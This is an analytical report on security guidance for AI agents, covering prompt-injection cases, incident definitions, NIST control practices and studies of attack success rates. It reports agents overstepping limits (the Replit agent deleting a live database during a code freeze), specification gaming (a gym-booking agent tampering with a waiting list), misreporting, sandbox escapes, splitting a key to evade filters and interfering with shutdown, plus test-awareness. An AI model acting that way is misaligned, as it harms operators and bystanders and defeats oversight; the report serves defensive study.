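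| Case | State of the guidance | What was old | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Described the attack, with controls too general to act on | Broad access and a way to send data out | Ordinary English acted as a command |
| Amazon Q | Good enough but not followed | A powerful token and an automatic release | The payload was a prompt |
| OpenClaw skills | Good enough for companies, little help to individuals | Malware that posed as useful software | Installing a text file could hand over the agent's access |
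| Cursor | Good enough but only partly followed | Stolen credentials and tampered software | Records of agents' sessions held the credentials |
| ZombieAgent | Described the attack, with an unsuitable control in SP 800-53 | An attacker who keeps access after the first attack | The attack persisted as a note in the agent's memory |
| Self-copying instructions | Described in part | Worms | Genuine messages carried the attack |

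The claim holds best for altered tools. The attacks on Amazon Q and Cursor didn't require fooling a language model, and controls from 2020 or earlier would have stopped both. The claim also holds for a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read a user's Gmail and documents. Constantin reports that another extension could forge a click and start one of nine built-in tasks, because Claude for Chrome never checked whether a real person had clicked. This made the assistant a confused deputy without any planted text. Web developers have long dealt with forged requests, and the remedy is to verify where a request came from.

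Planted instructions are harder to prevent than SQL injection, because the remedy for SQL injection, separating commands from data, doesn't work reliably inside a prompt. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI considers such attacks unlikely to go away completely. Calling this an input-handling problem is accurate, but it can mislead an organisation into thinking that buying a filter will solve it, even though EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter.

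Excess privilege is a more useful diagnosis, because limits on access work whether or not the model is fooled. But least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to older software. A payroll program needs access only to payroll records. Organisations bought Copilot to search all their email and files at once, and the attack used that ability. Reddy and Gujral propose keeping outside emails apart from internal documents, and acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information. Microsoft reportedly added an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, which makes the assistant safer but worse at answering questions about an organisation's customers.

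Amazon's later security bulletins support both sides of the argument with one product. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that instructions planted in a file could lead its assistants to run certain commands without asking the user. A team that relied only on its existing checklist could easily have missed this new kind of attack, although a conventional program could have demanded confirmation every time. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described a flaw in the software behind the same assistant. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. This is an old weakness that doesn't involve the model, so a team that concentrated only on prompt injection would have missed it.

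## Harmful actions that no attacker ordered

The planted instructions, altered tools and false memories described so far all came from an outsider, and most advice on responding to an incident assumes there is one. It tells responders to work out how the intruder got in, lock them out, change the passwords and restore the damaged files. Little of this helps if the open-source maintainers' coding agent publishes a release because it can't run the tests. The maintainers gave the agent the publishing secret themselves, so nobody broke in. Changing the secret achieves nothing if they then give the agent the new one, and restoring from a backup brings back the same agent with the same access.

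Advice about dishonest employees is a closer match, because employees also have legitimate access. But that advice relies partly on motives and deterrents, and the threat of losing a job can't deter an agent.

### Misread intent, specification gaming and overstepping

Agents go wrong without an attacker in at least three ways, which call for different safeguards.

| Kind | What happens | Example with the coding agent | Safeguard most likely to help |
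|---|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | The agent acts on a wrong understanding of the request | Asked to "remove old releases", it deletes versions that people still use | A person confirms anything irreversible |
| Specification gaming | The agent meets the letter of a goal against its purpose | Told to make every test pass, it deletes the test that fails | A check on the result that the agent can't alter |
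| Overstepping | The agent does something outside its permitted scope | It publishes a release when its task was to propose a fix | Permissions that make the action impossible |

Permissions are the most reliable of these safeguards, but they do little to prevent specification gaming. The coding agent needs to edit tests to do its job, and deleting a test takes the same write access as correcting it. The deletion may not break any stated rule either, even if it hides a serious bug.

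These kinds of harmful action also overlap. An agent that games its goal may overstep its limits in the process, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the agent misread an instruction or disregarded it.

### Documented cases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds applications from instructions in plain English. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. This happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

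The code freeze was only text in a prompt, so no conventional software enforced it. Masad's remedy would work whether the agent had misread the freeze or ignored it, because an agent with access only to a test database can't delete the live one.

In a smaller case from Australia, an AI assistant harmed someone who had nothing to do with it. The assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ABC News reported the case on 10 August, and ASD (2026), the signals intelligence agency that runs the country's cyber security centre, responded the next day. ASD treats the case as an example of specification gaming, since the user did get the booking. It was arguably overstepping too, although the user may never have thought to forbid tampering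 with a waiting list.

ASD repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would not have prevented this incident, because most people would consider booking a gym class very low-risk. ASD's more useful recommendation is that a person should review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that may affect other users. The gym's software could also have refused early bookings, whoever asked for them. ASD warns online service operators that agents might find and exploit such weaknesses quickly and at scale.

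The most serious cases came from AI companies' own tests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said over the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from sandboxes, test environments meant to be isolated from real systems, and hacked real organisations and websites. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that by 10 September OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that the incidents went further than they had first reported.

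An agent in a hacking test may be told to break into a system. If the developer meant it to attack a practice target and it attacks a real company instead, that attack is uninstructed. The case is less clear if the developer accidentally connected the test sandbox to the internet and never told the agent which targets were off limits.

Nobody has a good count of these incidents. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 since 2022, including deleted databases, unauthorised financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. According to Johnson, many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred in one summer. That is a guess about what monitoring missed, but even the confirmed cases are hard to reconcile with a total of 30,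 since OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms.

One incident Mawson describes is close to what the open-source maintainers have to fear. An OpenAI agent trying to obtain another team's work published a secret access key on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It split the key into pieces to evade security controls. A filter that looks for exact copies of a credential would miss this, and the agent found the workaround without an attacker's help.

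### Two definitions of an incident

An organisation's definition of an incident affects whether anyone starts the response plan, keeps the evidence or tells the people affected. NIST's general guidance is SP 800-61r3, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) set out in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. It takes its definition from a US law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, or FISMA. An event is a cybersecurity incident if it meets either of two conditions:

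- It actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, "without lawful authority".
- It violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or an organisation's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

The coding agent's unapproved release clearly endangers integrity, because users receive code that nobody checked. It is harder to settle whether the agent lacked lawful authority. The maintainers gave it the publishing secret, which the registry accepted as proof of permission, but they could argue that they had authorised the agent only to propose fixes. The answer would then depend on what they wrote down or can be taken to have meant.

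The second condition works better, provided a relevant policy exists. If the project's rules allow only maintainers to publish, the release breaks them. Many small projects have no such rule, and many companies wrote their acceptable use policies for staff.

Anthropic and Microsoft objected in March 2026 that FISMA and SP 800-61 don't fit authorised agents, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary. The objection is fair for the first condition but too strong for the second, which doesn't require an intruder. Nelson and colleagues also define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone may exploit or that an event may "accidentally trigger". However, all seven of their example incidents involve an attacker, so a reader who relies on them could easily overlook an agent acting by itself.

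Their recovery advice has a similar bias. Before returning restored systems to use, a team should check them for indicators of compromise, which the glossary defines as signs of an attack. The unapproved release would leave none. The same recommendation also includes fixing the root causes, which is more helpful because it could lead the maintainers to take the publishing secret away from the agent.

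Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) argues that the approach to detection in frameworks such as SP 800-61 doesn't adequately address decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or "uncontrollable abnormal behavior". A team that can't tell how far an incident reached may shut down far more than it needs to.

NIST had begun looking for a better definition by May 2026. At a workshop that month, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from incidents where a system's use or malfunction causes harm. Response teams would have to plan for a very mixed second group, which included specification gaming as well as false statements by chatbots and criminals' use of AI to build weapons.

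The "SI control incident", which NIST, NSA and CISA defined in October, is much narrower. An event qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- An agent takes significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed them.
- They compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit.

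The definition doesn't require harm, so an escape from a sandbox counts even if the agent does nothing outside it. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which no control incident occurred but there was an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

The agencies explain that the two definitions are "not coextensive" because a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or information. An agent that hacks another company without being told to causes an incident of both kinds. An agent that moves machinery in a way its operator had not authorised can cause a control incident that is not a cybersecurity incident.

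| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A planted bug report makes the coding agent reveal the publishing secret | Yes | No, because an attacker directed it |
| The coding agent publishes a release without approval | Yes, if this breaks a security or acceptable use policy; otherwise arguable | Yes |
| An agent escapes from a test and hacks another company | Yes | Yes |
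| An agent makes a payment outside its task | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The coding agent tries to publish and the registry refuses | Arguable | Probably a near-miss |
| The coding agent deletes a failing test that it was allowed to edit | Probably not | Doubtful |

Neither definition covers the case in the last row. Specification gaming can do real damage without breaking a rule, unless the maintainers argue that "don't hide bugs" was an implicit policy. The gym case also depends on an implicit instruction. The agent broke the gym's rules, but the gym was not its operator, so this is a control incident only if the user implicitly told the agent to book within the rules. That assumption seems reasonable, but two assessors could disagree about it.

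### Why injected instructions don't count

NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. They treat an agent running on a deliberately backdoored model the same way. Separating these cases from uninstructed actions is sensible, even though the operator never wanted what the agent did, because the remedies differ. After an injection, responders need to find the planted text and whoever supplied it, whereas after an uninstructed action they need to find out why the agent chose it and whether it would do so again.

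Responders often can't tell at first whether an attacker ordered the harmful action. A log of only the agent's actions would look the same in both cases. Responders also need the text the agent read beforehand, which is another reason to keep prompts and tool results. Some incidents will be mixed. For example, an attacker might ask an agent for a file, and the agent might then decide on its own to bypass an access control that the attacker didn't know about.

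The agencies' press release (NSA, 2026) blurs the distinction by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". Read literally, that description would include prompt injection and exclude a harmless escape, so an organisation that relied on it would record the wrong incidents.

### The ten practices

The agencies intend the ten practices in their October document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Most of the practices extend familiar security work.

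| Practice | Ordinary or new? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Mostly ordinary | Least privilege and network limits are standard, but the agent is now one of the threats |
| 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Mostly ordinary | Drills are standard, but criteria for control incidents are new |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Ordinary method, new target | The suspicious account is one the organisation set up itself |
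| 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Partly new | The monitor may itself be an AI model |
| 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Mostly ordinary | The evidence has to include what the agent read |
| 6. Stopping unwanted activity | Partly new | Some agents have interfered with shutdown controls |
| 7. Strengthening containment before work resumes | Largely new | The cause of the incident goes back to work |
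| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Ordinary | Organisations already do this after a data breach |
| 9. Notifying government | Ordinary | Many organisations already report serious cyber incidents |
| 10. Sharing information publicly | Ordinary | Companies already publish accounts of breaches |

Several of the ten measures in the first practice would work well for the coding agent, and would also have been good advice in 2020. The maintainers should give the agent only the access it needs, run it in single-use infrastructure, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and have a quick way to stop it.

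Nine of the ten measures have a reference to existing cybersecurity guidance. The exception is giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any restrictions. This takes little effort and makes an incident easier to recognise, because the agent's actions can be compared with the stated scope. But the Replit agent was given a clear restriction and deleted the database anyway, so instructions can't replace permissions.

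The agencies tell developers to design security controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". Many teams have tolerated small mistakes inside a test environment because only their own staff and software could reach them, but that is no longer safe if the software under test looks for such mistakes. The agencies also tell developers to limit the ways an agent can persist, particularly by copying its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), a risk that an older catalogue would have had little reason to mention.

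Monitoring is probably the hardest part to get right. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson, who reports this, notes that the agencies caution against relying on AI alone. They want both people and AI systems to test the safeguards by attacking them. AI systems should do this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, since the testing agent might also exceed its scope.

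The document also encourages companies to work with independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, including METR, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to trace an intrusion through a network, but they may have little experience of working out why a model took an action.

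### People outside the company

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the NIST document leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under its guidance, developers should create channels for affected third parties to report incidents and send information, and practice 8 is to coordinate with those parties. But these steps are voluntary, and victims can't require developers to take them.

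A company hacked by an escaped agent can still use SP 800-61r3. From the company's point of view, the attack is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the usual advice about containing intruders and restoring systems applies. But the company lacks information that only the developer has, such as what the agent copied and whether the data remains in the developer's logs. SP 800-61r3 recommends following the rules in supplier contracts on sharing incident information, but the victim of an escaped agent may have no contract with its developer and may not even know whose agent it was.

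Parnes's criticism is therefore strongest on notification. A reporting channel helps a victim who already suspects a particular developer, but the customer removed from the gym's waiting list probably wouldn't have known that an agent was involved. Requiring developers to trace and notify the people affected would help more, though a voluntary document can't impose that requirement.

### Applying the three tests

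Earlier publications had warned of the danger in general terms but gave a small team little to put in place. Somani, Friedman and colleagues published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* at the research organisation RAND on 30 July 2025, a year before the summer's sandbox escapes. It described situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It proposed developing comprehensive emergency response protocols, which had yet to be written. In January 2026, CAISI named specification gaming by uncompromised models as a risk, while still asking which safeguards work.

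SP 800-53, by contrast, had for years included least privilege and restrictions on changes to live systems, which would have limited the damage at Replit, though it didn't describe an agent that acts without orders. It was *controlled* and *timely* for anyone who thought to apply it to an agent. Lemkin was a customer trying out a product, so the responsibility fell mainly on Replit, which could separate the databases for everybody.

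OWASP's list for agents was the first of these publications to include both a name for this risk and measures aimed at agents. It came out in December 2025, after the Replit incident but before the gym case and the sandbox escapes, and included an entry for rogue agents and the principle of least agency. The joint guidance from ASD's cyber security centre and its partners followed in May 2026, with a warning about harmful shortcuts and advice to prioritise containment. Both pass the *timely* test for the incidents of that summer, though neither was written mainly for companies testing their most capable models.

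Those companies had less excuse than the gym's customer. According to Johnson, cybersecurity experts said the test environments lacked both adequate technical controls and outside tools to monitor what the models could reach. Developers could have restricted a sandbox's network access without a new definition. The October document passes the first two tests because it names the failure precisely and gives usable measures, but it was published after the incidents that prompted it.

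## What studies show about coverage and whether controls hold

The last two sections described how guidance fared in particular incidents. Researchers have also tried to measure it more broadly, some by checking published frameworks and threat modelling methods against long lists of threats, and others by attacking working agents to see whether their defences hold. The results depend heavily on who wrote the list and who designed the attacks.

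### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The frameworks include OWASP's list for agents, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They don't include SP 800-53, but they do include a US Defense Department guide that adapts a closely related catalogue to AI.

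To compile the threats, the researchers wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. A generative AI model used this description to propose about 1,700 threats. A professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed these, and the team revised or removed any that were redundant, inaccurate or off the subject. They grouped the threats into 193 main items in nine categories and scored each framework on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation.

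The scale starts at 1, so a framework gets a point even for a threat it does not address. Every framework scored 1 on five of the items, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as having no coverage, "even indirect".

OWASP's list ranked first, with 65.3% coverage, meaning that it scored 2 or 3 on 126 of the 193 threats. It scored 3, which requires a specific safeguard, on only 28 threats (14.5%). Reading the coverage figure as the share of threats with a specific safeguard would therefore overestimate that share by a factor of 4.5.

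OWASP's average of 1.798 out of 3 looks like 60%, but the scale starts at 1, so a framework with no relevant guidance would still appear to score 33%. Subtracting that minimum from both numbers gives (1.798 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1), or about 40%. Nguyen and colleagues make this adjustment in their overall ranking, but not in the averages they report for each category. The table applies the adjustment to the four frameworks with the broadest coverage.

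| Framework | Items scored 2 or 3 | Items scored 3 | Average, rescaled to run from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for agents | 65.3% | 14.5% | 40% |
| The Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% | 33% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% | 33% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% | 31% |

The 16 frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, the risks from agents that behave differently on the same input, with an average score of 1.231 (12% after rescaling). Data leakage came next at 1.340 (17%), and even the strongest category, memory poisoning, averaged 1.578 (29%). These averages include documents that weren't written as security catalogues, such as a set of ethical guidelines that covered 6.2% of the items, so an organisation that chose its framework well would do better than the average.

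Nguyen and colleagues say in their abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, but their own scores contradict this. OWASP averaged 2.16 on the items about identity and provenance, so it must have covered at least 58% of them, even if every item it covered scored 3. Elsewhere, the researchers claim only that no category's average across all 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, the level at which they consider that most frameworks give meaningful coverage, and this does fit the scores. The abstract might still be right if "coverage" meant a score of 3, but the 65.3% figure uses the looser meaning.

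The five items that no framework covered are less alarming than they sound. Three concern specialised planning methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program simulates many possible sequences of moves. Another concerns attackers exploiting the way agents save resources. The last is a catch-all category, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no framework could be expected to address by name.

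A bigger problem is that the researchers told the AI model to propose only threats that differ from the documented risks of single AI systems, including those in NIST's publications. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but it leaves out many of the threats that existing guidance handles best. Every item also counts equally. Injection has 7 of the 193 items, while non-determinism and data leakage have 34 each, so a framework that dealt perfectly with injected instructions would earn less than 4% of the available marks for doing so. The researchers describe their threats as plausible, which doesn't mean that anyone has seen them in a real product.

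The study is most useful for choosing a starting point. OWASP's list has the most direct safeguards of the 16 frameworks, which is consistent with its early coverage of uninstructed actions. But the scores measure only what the documents contain, so a framework could score 3 for recommending a safeguard that fails.

### Comparing threat modelling methods

To compare threat modelling methods, researchers need a list of the threats that a good analysis should find. Nobody has a complete list for any real system, so researchers use an existing list or write their own, and their choice can determine which method scores best.

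In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat modelling methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and generates market reports. They chose the methods from a literature search that began with 337 papers. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for each group of assets. ADMIn covers attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI is partly automated and draws on external threat collections, including MITRE ATLAS.

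The answer key was OWASP's list for language-model applications. One of its ten risks did not apply to the system, which left nine.

| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (overloading the system or running up its costs) | Found | Found | Found |
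| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Missed all five | Missed all five | Missed all five |

The first method failed to find prompt injection, even though the system's main job is to read messages from outsiders. The gap on excessive agency also matters, because OWASP uses this term for a system with more power or freedom than it needs, which is the risk on the list closest to an uninstructed action.

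This answer key favours checklists. A team that read out the OWASP list would have scored nine out of nine, while a threat peculiar to this company would not have counted. The key may also have helped ThreatFinderAI, since another OWASP collection is one of its sources. The results are therefore poor evidence that threat modelling finds less than a checklist, but better evidence that these three methods overlook relevant risks, because some of those they missed clearly applied. For example, the company bought its language model as a cloud service, so it did have supply chain risks.

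Seven of the company's developers, who had not used the methods themselves, read the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They said threat modelling would be easier to adopt with short training sessions, links to their existing work-tracking system, and templates such as checklists.

A second comparison concerns Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets shopping agents pay for things on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2. The researchers then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to perform a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five ways of deploying the protocol. Another language model compared the output with the catalogue,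 and the researchers checked the matches by hand.

STRIDE-GPT found 19 of the 48 threats in full and 13 in part, and missed 16. All 124 of its suggestions matched something already in the catalogue.

The MAESTRO catalogue was the answer key, so MAESTRO scored 48 out of 48 by definition, and the result doesn't show that it finds 50% more threats than STRIDE. The researchers also compared five automated runs of STRIDE-GPT with a catalogue that experts had developed and refined. Some of the 16 misses may not be real, because the hand check covered only the matches. Two outside annotators examined the 16 threats, but their task was to confirm that each was valid and distinct from the ones STRIDE-GPT had found. The researchers did give STRIDE-GPT the same description of the payment process that they had used for the catalogue, which worked in its favour.

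Analysts can learn more from which threats STRIDE-GPT missed than from its total. It found 8 of the 9 threats in which someone misuses another party's authority, but only 6 of the 10 in which manipulated text or tool results change what a transaction means. The weaker result fits the earlier example of the coding agent, where every STRIDE question had a reassuring answer but an attacker could still reach the publishing secret through a planted bug report. STRIDE-GPT also found only 3 of the 7 threats to accountability, which is surprising because repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories.

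Aviv and colleagues also tested whether people agree on how serious a threat is. Eight raters applied a fixed rubric to threats from the catalogue, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rating. This suggests that analysts can rate threats quite consistently once someone has found them.

Finding threats is harder, as it was before language models. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report that a 2015 study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen concluded that STRIDE is relatively slow and prone to false negatives, or threats that analysts overlook. Counting false negatives also requires an answer key, and the same analysts will score worse against a longer one.

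None of these studies tested STPA, so the case for using it to find uninstructed actions rests on how the method works, without any measured advantage. A fairer comparison would give each team the same system and amount of time, then check their results against flaws that a separate group found by attacking the finished product.

### Fixed tests and new attacks

In January 2025 the US government's AI testing institute, now CAISI, tried to hijack an agent with planted instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that known attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks raised the rate to 81%. An organisation that had tested only known attacks could have concluded that its agent resisted most attacks.

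The models of that time are obsolete, but fixed tests still have the same weakness, because developers can train a model or tune a filter until it stops every attack in a published set. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. Buyers should therefore ask how a supplier obtained its figures. Nguyen and colleagues repeat a Microsoft result in which marking outside text cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. This large improvement would mean much more if the attackers had known about the marking and tried to defeat it.

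Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition to collect new attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in material that an agent would read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final message. The second condition matters because many users read only that message.

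Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding agents did best, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 4.8% for agents that call other tools. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the competitors showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

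More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the link between scores on a difficult science test and resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more. NIST has reported that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. An organisation that switches its agent to a more capable model therefore can't assume that the new model will be more secure.

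The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, and the results show that a fixed test can be misleading. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who used only those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, even though competitors had broken it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The 44 attacks collected from Opus, however, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, so a test set needs to include attacks that have beaten strong models.

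The competition's percentages do not predict how often real attacks will succeed. Competitors could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers often would not. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which seemed to help the one model tested both with and without it. The rates may therefore be too high. But they also average over every failed attempt, including those of beginners. When the researchers reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models that had originally fallen for them, at least half worked again. A criminal who has found or bought a working attack has those odds of success rather than 0.5%.

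These results are from models released in 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the organiser, Gray Swan, held further rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents. Testing production agents is an improvement because it includes the scaffolding and safeguards that customers use.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

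A short test can easily miss an attack success rate of 1%, but a persistent attacker can exploit it. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The table gives the same calculation for other rates, including the lowest and highest in the competition and the rate for coding agents.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
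|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are often not independent. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating the attacks in CAISI's experiment raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, two attempts would have passed 80%. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time and others hardly ever did, so repeating those added little. An attacker who sends the same message 100 times may therefore do worse than the table suggests, while one who learns from each failure may do better.

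The assumption of independence is more reasonable when someone attacks many targets once each. Suppose a criminal plants one malicious bug report in each of 100 projects that use similar coding agents. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, no single project is in much danger, but the criminal has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Maintainers who considered only the risk to their own project would see no reason to worry about a library they depend on, even though that library might be compromised.

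Filters and training can still be worthwhile. Cutting an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the attempts needed for an even chance of success, from about 69 to 138. That is a real obstacle if each attempt costs money or might alert the maintainers, but it matters little if the attacker can send emails for free. To keep the risk below 5% over 100 independent attempts, the maintainers would have to cut the success rate to about one in 2,000, a tenth of the lowest rate in the competition.

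### Enforcement outside the model

The number of attempts doesn't matter if conventional software refuses the action every time, as the registry does for an account without the publishing secret. This is the main reason many respondents to NIST's January request wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model.

The request printed in the Federal Register (2026) mentions least privilege and zero trust, in which a system verifies each request wherever it comes from. Both are established practices that conventional software can enforce. The document also mentions an instruction hierarchy, a newer idea in which a model is trained to give some instructions priority over others. This safeguard depends on the model behaving as its developer intended.

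Google's approach to agent security combines the two, according to Nguyen and colleagues. One layer uses policy engines, conventional programs that check each action an agent requests. The other uses AI models to spot attacks and review the agent's plans. The policy engines work much like the tool-call checks that Doshi and colleagues designed for a calendar agent. For the coding agent, an engine should base its decisions on facts that the model can't alter, such as which account is in use and whether the agent has read a public bug report.

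The engine can use information-flow control, which labels data and follows where it goes, to track what the agent has read. A bug report would carry the label "untrusted", and so would anything the agent wrote after reading it. A rule could then stop untrusted material from triggering a release. As with limits on what the agent may remember, the difficulty is that it reads bug reports all day, so the maintainers would have to approve a great many actions, start a fresh session for each report, or relax the rule.

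Dziemian and colleagues also conclude that training models alone is not enough. One family of very similar attacks worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests a general weakness in how language models follow instructions. They recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

But their competition also shows what an enforcement layer can't stop, because they chose harmful actions closely related to the agent's task. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. In another, a coding agent inserts a back door while fixing a bug. An email assistant needs to mark messages as read and a coding agent needs to change code, so a rule that blocked these actions would make both agents useless. To allow the actions without letting the attacks through,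 a rule would have to distinguish harmful uses from helpful ones.

AP2 is a more detailed example. Its signed mandates are a form of enforcement outside the model, because a merchant or payment company can verify a signature without relying on the shopping agent. Aviv and colleagues still demonstrated attacks for all eight threats they rated high risk, and several of these attacks left every signature valid. In one scenario, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50 and ended up authorising up to $80. The signature was valid because the user had approved the mandate, but the merchant had influenced its contents.

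Better rules would have stopped this attack. Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen should show the exact maximum and that conventional software should reject any amount above the user's stated limit. A program can enforce a price limit by comparing two numbers, but it is much harder to write a rule that checks whether a product matches what the user had in mind, or whether a code change fixes a bug.

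An enforcement layer also needs information from a reliable source. In AP2's reference implementation, the shopping agent supplied some of the risk information that payment companies used to decide whether to require extra proof of identity. Nobody verified that information, so the companies could apply their rules correctly and still make the wrong decision. The coding agent's maintainers would make the same mistake if their policy engine relied on the agent's own report that its task was authorised, instead of checking a record that only the maintainers could change.

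Adding a person doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which reviewers face so many requests that they approve them without reading properly. They also describe approval screens that summarise a complicated set of actions in a few harmless-sounding words. Human approval is more useful if an organisation reserves it for the few actions that rules can't settle and has conventional software write the description that the reviewer sees.

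Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that checks whether an AP2 system is exposed to the threats in their catalogue. Its first layer applies fixed checks to code and settings, the second uses a language model to look for inconsistencies between parts of the system, and the third attacks a test copy. They tried it on four versions of their own test system, which together contained 18 known weaknesses, and it found 14 with all three layers on. Each layer found at least one weakness that the other two missed, so assessors have good reason to combine inspection with live attacks.

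All four weaknesses it missed involved attempts to manipulate what an agent understands or intends. These are also the threats that an outside enforcement layer handles worst, so they most need checking, yet a clean scan would offer the least reassurance about them.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model works out that it is being tested. A model that behaves more carefully during tests will look safer than it is. It might instead take a risk because it believes nothing in the test is real. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, calls this problem evaluation awareness and has asked NIST to support work on it.

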